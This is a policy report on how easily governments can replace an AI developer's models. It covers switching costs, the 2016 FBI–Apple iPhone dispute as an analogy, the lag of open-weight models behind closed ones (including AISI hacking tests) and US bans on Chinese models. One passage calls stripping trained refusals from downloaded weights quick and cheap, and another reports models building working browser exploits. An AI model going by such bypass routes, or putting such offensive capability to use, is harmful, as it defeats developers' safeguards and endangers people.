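Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the customer's own examples, makes leaving harder. It changes the model's weights, and those changes are useless in a different model. The customer can keep its examples, but it must pay to repeat the training and test the result. Nagle and Yue left fine-tuned models out of their study, so their figures omit some of the customers who would probably find switching hardest.

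Staff who use a model every day learn which tasks they can trust it with and how to phrase difficult requests, and some of that knowledge is wrong for its replacement. Farrell and Klemperer call this a learning cost, which a customer incurs only once, so staff who know two models can go back to the first without relearning it. A transactional cost recurs with every switch. Testing software on a new model is mostly a transactional cost, because the old model will probably have changed by the time the agency returns to it.

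An agency that keeps a second model ready can do some of the work of switching early by using that model regularly, though the Azure figures suggest that few firms give a second model much work. Simple tasks would be the easiest to start with. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers used much less capable models for translation than for programming, with average scores on a general index of ability of 0.32 for translation and 0.51 for programming. On military networks, switching models also requires security approval.

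### Whether personal agents create platform-like lock-in

All of this evidence concerns models that businesses and developers reach through software. Personal agents might be harder to leave. An agent can read a person's email, keep their calendar and buy things through accounts they have connected to it. After a year, it has also stored a lot about their habits. Someone who switches agents has to reconnect every account and start again without that stored information.

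Moving to a new AI agent has a large switching cost, but that alone is not a network effect. One person can switch, and the new agent works just as well even if their friends keep the old one.

A network effect would appear if agents worked better with others from the same company, for example if two people's agents could arrange a meeting only when both came from one supplier. It would also appear if shops and banks built connections only for the most popular agent, much as software makers favour a popular computer. Either way, the effect would depend on how compatible rival companies' agents were. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. A company whose agent was well ahead would therefore have a reason to make it incompatible with its rivals'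 agents. The OpenRouter studies can't show whether this is happening because, as Fradkin points out, they don't cover people who use a developer's own apps.

The objection is stronger when a government acts as a regulator. If millions of citizens ran their daily lives through one company's agent, blocking that company would be unpopular, and ministers might hesitate longer than Moraes did. A government choosing agents for its own staff has more control. If its departments' agents exchanged work in a format that only one supplier's agents could read, a department that switched alone could no longer exchange work with the others, much as a user who leaves a social platform loses contact with the people still on it. But the government could order all its departments to switch together. This would be slower and more expensive than replacing one agency's model, and outside contractors that exchanged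 work with those agents would have to switch too.

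## The FBI's third-party iPhone unlock in the 2016 Apple dispute

In early 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it open a locked iPhone. It dropped the attempt when another company opened the phone for about $900,000, which gave the FBI the access it wanted without Apple changing its position.

### The locked phone and the court order

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died the same day in a shoot-out with police. The next day FBI agents searching a car found the iPhone 5C that Farook used for work. His employer, the county health department, owned the phone and agreed to a search, but didn't know the passcode. The FBI could not safely guess the passcode, because the phone was probably set to destroy the key to its data after ten wrong attempts. Agents had obtained the phone's online backups, but the latest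 was from 19 October, about six weeks before the attack.

On 16 February 2016 prosecutors asked a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, to order Apple to help. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) proposed that Apple write software for this one phone that would switch off the erase function and the delays between guesses, and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. Apple could keep the software on its premises while the FBI sent in guesses remotely. Pym granted the order that day without hearing from Apple.

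Apple refused, and on 19 February the government asked Pym to enforce the order. Six days later, Apple asked her to cancel it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Apple argued that the code would open a back door to all such phones, which others could exploit. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other technology companies filed briefs supporting Apple. Pym was due to hear both sides on 22 March.

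On the afternoon of 21 March, prosecutors asked Pym to call off the hearing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Ex Parte Application for a Continuance* (2016) explains that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone on 20 March, and that the FBI needed time to check that it wouldn't damage the data. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Reporter's Transcript of Oral Proceedings* (2016) records the telephone conference on the request. Apple's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, argued that the news "nullifies the necessity argument" on which the order rested. The prosecutor, Tracy Wilkison, answered that it was too early to tell, because many people had offered methods since the case began and those methods had failed. Pym agreed that the need for Apple's help was now "up in the air", cancelled the hearing and suspended her order.

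A week later, on 28 March, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court in *Government's Status Report* (2016) that the FBI had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The next day, in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, Pym (2016) withdrew the original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot, so she never decided whether the original order had been lawful.

The FBI kept the price and the supplier's name secret. In April its director, James Comey, said the FBI had paid more than he would earn in his remaining seven years and four months in the job, which implied at least $1.3 million. About a week later, several government officials told Reuters that the price was under $1 million (Fortune, *The FBI Paid Less Than People Thought*, 2016). Senator Dianne Feinstein, who sat on the committee that oversees the FBI, put the price at $900,000 in a public hearing (Tucker, *Sen.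 Feinstein cites fee she says FBI paid for hacking tool*, 2017). Her spokesman wouldn't say whether this was an estimate or came from an FBI briefing.

In 2021 the Washington Post identified the supplier as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. Until then, people had generally believed it was the Israeli company Cellebrite (Schneier, 2021, *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone*). BGR's summary of the Post's story, *The True Story Of How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's*, gives the price as $900,000.

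### Why a working alternative ended the case

The prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. A judge had already authorised the search of the phone, and the prosecutors argued that an order to Apple would make that search possible.

The main precedent was *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI had wanted to record the numbers dialled from the telephones of a suspected gambling business, but the telephone company would not lease it the lines it needed to do this discreetly. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a judge could order the company to help. It reasoned that the company was not too far removed from the crime, since the suspects were using its lines, and that the work took little effort and the FBI would pay for it. The Court also saw "no conceivable way" to carry out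 the surveillance without the company, because the FBI had searched exhaustively for another place to attach its equipment without alerting the suspects and found none.

In the San Bernardino case, prosecutors argued that Apple met all three tests. On the third, they said that only Apple could write software that the phone would accept. Christopher Pluhar, an FBI agent, swore that he had consulted Apple's staff and the FBI's own experts and had found no other feasible method. The order therefore depended on Apple's help being necessary, which would no longer be true if a sufficiently skilled outsider found another way into the phone.

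A customer with a good enough alternative supplier can get better terms from its present one. But when a government asks a judge to compel a company because nobody else can help, as the US government did here, its claim is much weaker once somebody else can. The FBI couldn't have used Azimuth's method to put pressure on Apple, because telling Apple about it would have given the company its best defence.

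The Supreme Court did not specify how bad an alternative must be before the government can ignore it. It also cited an earlier ruling that the Act is not limited to orders a court physically needs to do its work. The government might therefore still have had a case if the only alternative had been very slow or likely to destroy the data. That is why Wilkison wanted time for tests before Pym cancelled anything. Once the FBI had copied the data, it no longer needed Apple's help.

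### The Brooklyn case

Three weeks before the scheduled San Bernardino hearing, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, had ruled on the same legal question. Drug enforcement agents had seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case. The phone ran an older operating system, and Apple could unlock it without writing new software. Apple had helped in at least 70 such cases and was willing to do so again if a court lawfully ordered it. But Orenstein doubted that the Act let him order Apple to help and asked for the company's views. Apple then opposed the order.

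Orenstein (2016), in *Memorandum and Order*, denied the government's request on 29 February. His main reason was that Congress had considered but not adopted legislation giving the government such help, so a court should not use the Act to grant the same power. He also found that the government had failed all three tests from the telephone case, including necessity.

The government's statements had undermined its claim to need Apple. In July 2015 prosecutors in the same district had told another judge that the Department of Homeland Security had a tool that could get past an iPhone's passcode. That phone ran newer software than Feng's, and both sides agreed that the newer software was harder to break. In October, when prosecutors asked for Apple's help with Feng's phone, they said their agents could not get in. When Orenstein asked about the difference, they replied that getting past a passcode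 depended on the device and that using the tool on Feng's phone carried a "non-trivial risk" of destroying the data. Orenstein decided he could not rely on any of these statements. He also wondered why the government had been willing to run that risk in one case and not the other.

The government had to prove that it needed Apple's help, so even an unreliable alternative damaged its case. A fuller account of the tools it had tried and their results might have helped, but would also have revealed more about what its agencies could do.

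The government then asked a district judge to reverse the decision, and kept pursuing this after the San Bernardino case ended. On 8 April the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) told the court that it would not change its request. On the public evidence, Azimuth's method didn't remove the need for Apple's help, because officials had described it as working on the iPhone 5C with a particular operating system. But on 21 April someone gave the prosecutors Feng's passcode. They entered it, and the next day the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) reported in a letter that it had access to the phone. It withdrew the application, so no higher court reviewed Orenstein's reasoning.

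It is hard to see why the government badly needed this phone. Agents had held it for about a year before they asked for a warrant to search it, and Feng had pleaded guilty in October 2015. Prosecutors argued that he still had to be sentenced and that they were looking for his suppliers and customers. Orenstein accepted that they were entitled to keep investigating, but the case still looks at least partly like an attempt to establish a legal power.

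### What the FBI knew and when it asked

Most of the evidence about the FBI's search for a way into the San Bernardino phone comes from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018). The inquiry began because Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, feared that some of the bureau's technical staff knew how to open the phone while its leaders were telling Congress and the court that the bureau could not. The inspector general found no evidence of this. The FBI could not open the phone when Comey testified in February and March 2016 or when prosecutors made their first filings, so those statements were not false at the time.

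But the FBI had not looked very hard for a way to unlock the phone. The search was run by the Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which examined phones mainly for criminal cases. The Remote Operations Unit specialised in breaking into computers and worked closely with outside vendors. Its chief told investigators that nobody had asked him for help until a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court application, when a senior manager asked whether anyone had a solution. He started calling vendors only after that.

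He already knew that one vendor had finished almost 90 per cent of a method for this phone model and operating system. The vendor had worked on it for many months but had since moved on to other projects. He said it made the remaining work a priority at his request. The vendor came back with a possible solution on 16 March and demonstrated it to FBI leaders on 20 March. Because the remaining work took about a month, the FBI might have opened the phone before going to court if the chief had called in December, though the vendor might not have been free then.

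The chief had not called earlier because he believed there was a "line in the sand" against using secret national security tools in criminal cases. The head of the cryptographic unit denied that there was such a line, but he had asked other units and agencies only what they already had and had not asked them to check with their vendors.

After seeing a draft, the FBI disputed part of this account. It told the inspector general that there had been no delay, because the vendor had been developing the method anyway as part of a larger project. A vendor representative had also told the FBI in November 2017 that the company had finished the work on its own initiative and then come forward. The inspector general gave more weight to the account of the Remote Operations chief, who managed the relationship with the vendor and whose account was consistent with the testimony of two other officials.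 In both versions, the chief knew before the court filing that a method was nearly complete, but the FBI's leaders and the prosecutors did not know.

Some evidence also suggests that officials preferred a court ruling to a technical solution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018), Hess said the bureau had regarded Farook's phone as "the poster child case" in its campaign for access to encrypted devices. The head of the cryptographic unit admitted he was frustrated when the case against Apple collapsed, and that he had complained to his colleague about bringing in a vendor. Hess suspected he had kept quiet about a solution so that the bureau could win in court. The inspector general did not find that he had hidden anything, but concluded that he may not have been interested in every possible solution.

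EFF (2018), a digital rights group that had long opposed the FBI's demand, read these findings as support for its view that the FBI cared more about the precedent than the phone. This goes too far, because one unit head wanted the ruling but another got the phone opened, and Hess had pressed her staff to ask everyone. A Justice Department spokeswoman's claim to Motherboard that the iPhone cases had never been about precedent is also hard to accept in full. BGR describes officials as relieved to have the phone open but disappointed to lose the chance of a ruling, which seems the most plausible account.

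The FBI had a better alternative to Apple's help than its leaders realised, and one of the people responsible for finding alternatives had a reason not to look for them. Governments may misjudge their position in other disputes for the same reason.

### Who gained

The FBI got into the phone but found little of value, which it could not have known before paying for the unlock. In April 2016 investigators still hoped the data would reveal accomplices or explain an 18-minute gap in their record of the couple's movements. The phone turned out to contain only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, the Los Angeles Times reported.

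The FBI could reuse the method on other iPhone 5Cs with the same operating system at no extra charge. Opening nine more would have cut the cost to $90,000 a phone. But about a month after the unlocking, a software company fixed the flaw the method depended on.

Apple made no concession and never had to write the software. It told Courthouse News that the case "should never have been brought". But the FBI now had a way into some iPhones, and Apple did not know what the weakness was. The FBI probably didn't know the details either. Officials told Reuters, in a story carried by Fortune (2016), that without the supplier's cooperation the FBI could not submit the method to the government's process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws.

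Neither side got a ruling that would settle later cases, which Apple had also wanted. In Brooklyn, Apple had urged Orenstein to decide the matter even though Feng had already pleaded guilty, because the government was making similar demands elsewhere. Orenstein counted about a dozen unresolved disputes of this kind. His decision does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive. Motherboard reported that after the government withdrew its Brooklyn request, it had no active All Writs Act cases against Apple, although a dispute over another phone in Boston was at an impasse.

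Apple and the government had the same dispute again four years later. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee, Mohammed Alshamrani, killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, and left behind two locked iPhones. In January 2020 Attorney General William Barr publicly called on Apple to help unlock them. Apple replied that it had already handed over the account data it held, and refused to build a way around its encryption. Unlike in 2016, the government did not seek a court order.

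In May 2020 Barr and the FBI's new director, Christopher Wray, announced that the FBI had opened both phones without Apple's help. They said the phones showed that Alshamrani had been in contact with al-Qaeda before the attack. According to Wray, no outside company had been able to help, so the FBI had developed its own method, which took months and would work on few other phones. He complained that investigators had needed the evidence much earlier. The FBI had again gained access without winning any concession from Apple, but this time the delay may have done more harm because the phones contained useful evidence.

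### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The FBI needed Azimuth's help only once. Azimuth's method was out of date within about a month, but this did not harm the San Bernardino investigation because the FBI's experts had already copied the data. A government that replaces an AI model needs the new one to work every day and to improve as other models improve. An intelligence agency that uses a model to sort through intercepted messages, for example, has new messages to sort each day, so it could not rely on a service that lasted only about a month.

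The phone case also offers little evidence about how good a substitute has to be, because an unlocking method either works or it doesn't. A method that was 90 per cent complete could not open the phone, and the finished method gave the FBI everything it had asked Apple for. AI models differ by degree. A weaker one might translate routine documents well but make too many mistakes in a long piece of analysis, so an agency can move the easy work to it and keep the hard work with its current model.

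The FBI bought a way around a restriction on a phone it already held, rather than replacing Apple's product with a rival's. The closest equivalent in AI would be removing the trained refusals from a model whose weights the agency has downloaded, which can be quick and cheap. A customer of a closed model normally can't do this, so it has to find another model if it can't accept the developer's limits.

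Apple also had nothing to lose when the FBI went elsewhere. The FBI was not paying for the help it wanted, except perhaps to cover Apple's costs, and Apple was glad to be rid of the request. An AI developer that loses a government contract loses revenue and perhaps influence over how the government uses AI, so a government's threat to go elsewhere puts some pressure on the developer that it could not have put on Apple. But if a developer objects on principle as firmly as Apple did, the government may still end up getting the work done elsewhere without the developer changing its rule.

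Apple's legal argument applies only in part to disputes over AI models. Apple could point to the FBI's alternative because courts applying the All Writs Act treat the government's need for a company's help as a reason to compel that help. The Pentagon's 2026 threats against Anthropic rested on other laws with their own tests, so the existence of rival models would not automatically defeat them.

The comparison works best when a government has a single, well-defined job. Suppose investigators seize an archive of a million documents in a foreign language, and the developer of their usual model refuses to let them process it. If a downloaded model can translate the archive accurately enough, they need it only until the job is done, so it doesn't matter that better models will appear next year. They could test the downloaded model on a few hundred documents before deciding whether to fight the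 developer. In San Bernardino, by contrast, the FBI had only just begun asking its vendors for help when prosecutors went to court.

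## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. On tests with private questions, which developers can't easily train for, the lag is longer, perhaps eight to ten months. No single figure is correct, because the same model can be three months behind on one test and seven months behind on another.

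### How to compute a lag

A lag is the capability gap expressed as time. To measure it, a researcher scores an open-weight model on a test, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counts the days between the two releases.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, can be used to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It combines the results of many tests into one number, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scores 152.0. The best closed model of October 2025, GPT-5 Pro, scored lower, at 150.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level, with a score of 153.1. GLM-5.2 was therefore 210 days, or about seven months, behind when it was released.

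An open-weight model's lag behind the frontier grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag on each date is the age of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about as well as Kimi. A government looking for a substitute on 3 December would have needed the 93-day figure.

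The lag also depends on which release date researchers use. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model as an online service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The lag is 52 days counting to the October date and 64 counting to the November date. The November date is better for judging when a government could have run the model independently, because customers of the online service depend on Moonshot much as Anthropic's customers depend on Anthropic.

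The estimated lag can depend more on how near-ties are treated than on the dates. In May 2026 Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then looked for the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for chance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months on this measure, and six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

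The stricter figure fits Epoch's other numbers better. The average gap in its study was 8 points, and the best closed models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so an 8-point gain takes them almost seven months.

All these figures show how long ago closed models were at the level of today's open-weight models. They don't show how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed models, which nobody can measure until it happens.

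### Tests of general ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it summarised as three months. The 90 per cent confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely and sometimes closed completely. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

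Epoch's May 2026 estimate of four months is half a month longer than its earlier one, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because Epoch had changed its method. The earlier study covered almost three years and measured the time between the two kinds of model reaching the same score. The later one averaged the daily gap over five months.

Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it keeps a common scale across several years. On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The longer American lag matters to any government that can't use Chinese models. By Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its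 weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

A single index becomes less useful over many years because tests eventually become too easy to tell strong models apart. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the history into three eras and chose different tests for each. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, ran most of the tests itself. They averaged the scores within each era and measured how long open-weight models took to overtake the closed model that began it.

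Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier halves with each era of AI development. In the early era, open-weight models didn't overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release. The next era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had learned to work through a problem at length before answering. An updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with it after 8.5 months. In the current era, in which models work as agents, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

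This pattern comes from only three eras and depends on which model the lag is measured from. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. An open-weight model that catches up with the model that opened an era can also still trail the frontier. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.7 four days before Kimi K2.6 came out.

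The leading companies have also sped up their releases. Cloutier and colleagues count a new frontier model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Open-weight developers therefore needed about two release intervals to catch up in the reasoning era and nearly three in the agent era, so by this measure they have not become faster relative to the leading companies.

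### Tests of hacking ability

Several government and private testers have measured hacking skills separately. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to problems for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

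The other kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about as far along as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

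AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it handled long tasks poorly. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

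In October 2026, Barry reported a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model, scored what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. This doesn't prove that the gap had widened since July, because AISI and Epoch used different tests, but a widening would not be surprising. In April 2026, AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability from two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it warned that its July result could not show whether open-weight models would match them.

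### Why one model has several lags

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks more than 300 open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index, puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind the frontier. Together with the other measurements, this makes five figures for the model's lag at release.

| Source | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
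| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The figures for DeepSeek V4-Pro are even further apart. It is 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 8.5 months behind on Epoch's, if near-ties don't count.

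Part of this comes from the choice of reference model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the earliest closed model with the same score. Anthropic had released a larger model, Opus 4.6, twelve days before Sonnet 4.6. If a stronger closed model has already passed a given score, measuring from a later model that matches the score makes the lag look shorter. For a government, the relevant reference model is the one it would lose. If it still uses last year's Claude, an open-weight model may already be as good.

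The measured gap also depends on what the tests cover. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests in the current version of the company's main index, which include programming, office work and very hard exam questions. An open-weight model that is strong at programming and weak at images will rank differently on an index with a different mix of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

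Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Once a test's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer can train on close imitations of them, which Cloutier and colleagues point out are easy to make. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise their scores on public ones.

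In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed models by about four to six months across nine public tests and by eight to ten months across eight private or mostly private ones. These lags are based on the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open-weight model doing the same, typically measured at steps of five percentage points.

Leaked questions may not account for all of that difference. To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese models through another hosting company instead of the developer's service. If that company has set the model up badly, the model will score below its true ability. Some of the private tests are also only partly private, and closed models have had more exposure to those questions than open-weight ones, which would make the lag look too long. Even so, eight to ten months is probably a better estimate of the lag than four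 to six for an agency whose work resembles no public test.

Open-weight models tend to trail the frontier by longer on long tasks than on short ones, partly because small errors add up over many steps. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 show this difference within a single model. Agencies that want a model to answer questions will therefore notice a smaller gap than agencies that want it to run a project.

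AISI gave every model the same number of attempts and the same token limit, but the open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the price of one attempt by Opus 4.5, a user could make more than 40 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts could close some of the gap on work where success is easy to check, such as getting a program to run. They would help much less with an intelligence assessment, because nobody can quickly tell which of 40 assessments is best.

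Open-weight developers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training their own model on them. Cloutier and colleagues mention this as one reason advances don't stay secret. Distillation can shorten the lag but is unlikely to remove it, since it can't start until the developer has access to the stronger model. It may also help more with the kinds of questions the developer thought to ask than with unfamiliar work. None of the measurements separates the effect of distillation from that of the developers' own research.

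The published lags cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos 114 days before it released Fable, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding 114 days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would more than double it. Open-weight developers also hold models back for testing, though probably for less time. Unreleased models matter to a government in a dispute only if the developer would have let it use them.

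Cloutier and colleagues thought that Kimi K3 might beat Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They said that Anthropic had built better software around its model and that test scores are an imperfect guide to real work. Although the opinion of one firm's staff is thin evidence, it is a useful check on all these scores because the staff had just run the tests and had good reason to take the results seriously.

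### What a month of lag represents

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. A four-month lag therefore amounts to almost 5 points at the faster rate and 2 points at the slower one.

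Progress also comes in jumps. Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September 2026, scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November its successor, Fable 5.2, had scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's best score rose by 8 points in about ten weeks, which equals the average gap between open-weight and closed models in Epoch's May study.

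Raschka's December figures show the same unevenness. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier by 93 days and scored 31 points less than Fable 5.2, the best closed model. Ergo was another 84 days behind Kimi but scored only 14 points less. A government that had to use Ergo instead of Kimi would nearly double its lag in days but increase its gap in points by less than half.

The effect can be even greater on a single test. The best score on Epoch's furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. At that average pace, a seven-month lag equals about 36 percentage points, enough to separate a model that usually answers correctly from one that usually doesn't. The same lag might make no visible difference on a test that closed models had almost mastered a year earlier.

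Points have a similar problem, since nobody has shown that each extra point on an index adds the same amount of useful work everywhere on the scale. A model that is well behind can also still do serious things. GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind on hacking, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it, for about $1,000 each. Someone who needed only those attacks would gain little from a better model.

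### Whether the gap will shrink

The catch-up times that Cloutier and colleagues measured suggest that the gap is shrinking, as does AISI's estimate, which fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports a similar decline, from almost 10 months at the end of 2024 to 2–3.5 months more recently. A plausible reason is that followers can find out what a frontier developer did without having to discover the method themselves. They know that the method works, and they can study the finished product and train on its answers.

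Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to confirm this. Willison reported that on the day it became available, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53). No previous model whose developer planned to release the weights had come so close to the top.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the shrinking lag on an Artificial Analysis index to zero. On the predicted date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The forecast had looked nearly right in late October, but closed models then moved ahead again. A straight line through past lags does not account for what the leading companies will release next.

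One reason to expect a wider gap is that the lag measured by the clock method, on both public and private tests, was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown by 2026. But on Artificial Analysis's index, the gap was widest for DeepSeek V3, released only a month before R1. That index puts V3 9.8 months behind, while Epoch's scores put it about three and a half months behind. This disagreement about past gaps makes it hard to tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

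The stronger arguments that the gap will widen concern money and data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may be able to keep training their models directly on feedback from users. The publisher of an open-weight model can't easily do this, because it can't see what people do with their own copies. Governments like being able to run such a model independently of its developer, but this also deprives the developer of information that would improve the model.

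Interconnects also regards the long-run gap as mainly economic, since revenue pays for further investment. Closed models earned nearly all the revenue in Nagle and Yue's OpenRouter data, and the open-weight models that have since gained ground there charge much less. In an earlier review of the field, Interconnects argued that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. If that is right, the lag could stay at a few months indefinitely while the tasks that only closed models can do become more valuable.

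Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles, which would account for both sets of evidence. It widens when a leading company finds a new way to make models more useful, and narrows as others work out how to copy it. The evidence fits this account better than it fits a steady trend in either direction, though it can't be used to predict when the next breakthrough will come. The timing of a dispute may therefore matter a good deal. If a government has a dispute with its developer just after a breakthrough, the available substitutes will be much weaker relative to the leading models than they were a few months earlier, or than they will be once others have copied the breakthrough.

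## Which substitute models a government can actually use

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the US government has banned some of them from its systems and distrusts the rest. It can realistically choose from only a handful of American open-weight models. Most of these are far behind the best closed models on long tasks, and the best of the American models did not exist when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026.

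### Chinese models

The clearest ban covers DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and to remove them from their systems. The order's release date is 24 July 2026, but the public notice did not appear until 20 October. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency can't avoid the ban by buying American software that contains a DeepSeek model. Agencies can ask for exceptions.

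The DHS order does not apply to national security systems. The defence authorisation act for 2026 separately directs the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

The DHS order against DeepSeek doesn't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, or GLM-5.3, because other Chinese companies make them. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed a bill that would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems. Congress had not passed it when he welcomed the DeepSeek order in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In July, officials were also considering purchasing restrictions and security warnings against Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Z.ai, which makes GLM, is already on the Commerce Department's Entity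 List under its other name, Zhipu. But that list mainly restricts what Americans can export to a company, and doesn't by itself stop an agency from downloading the company's weights.

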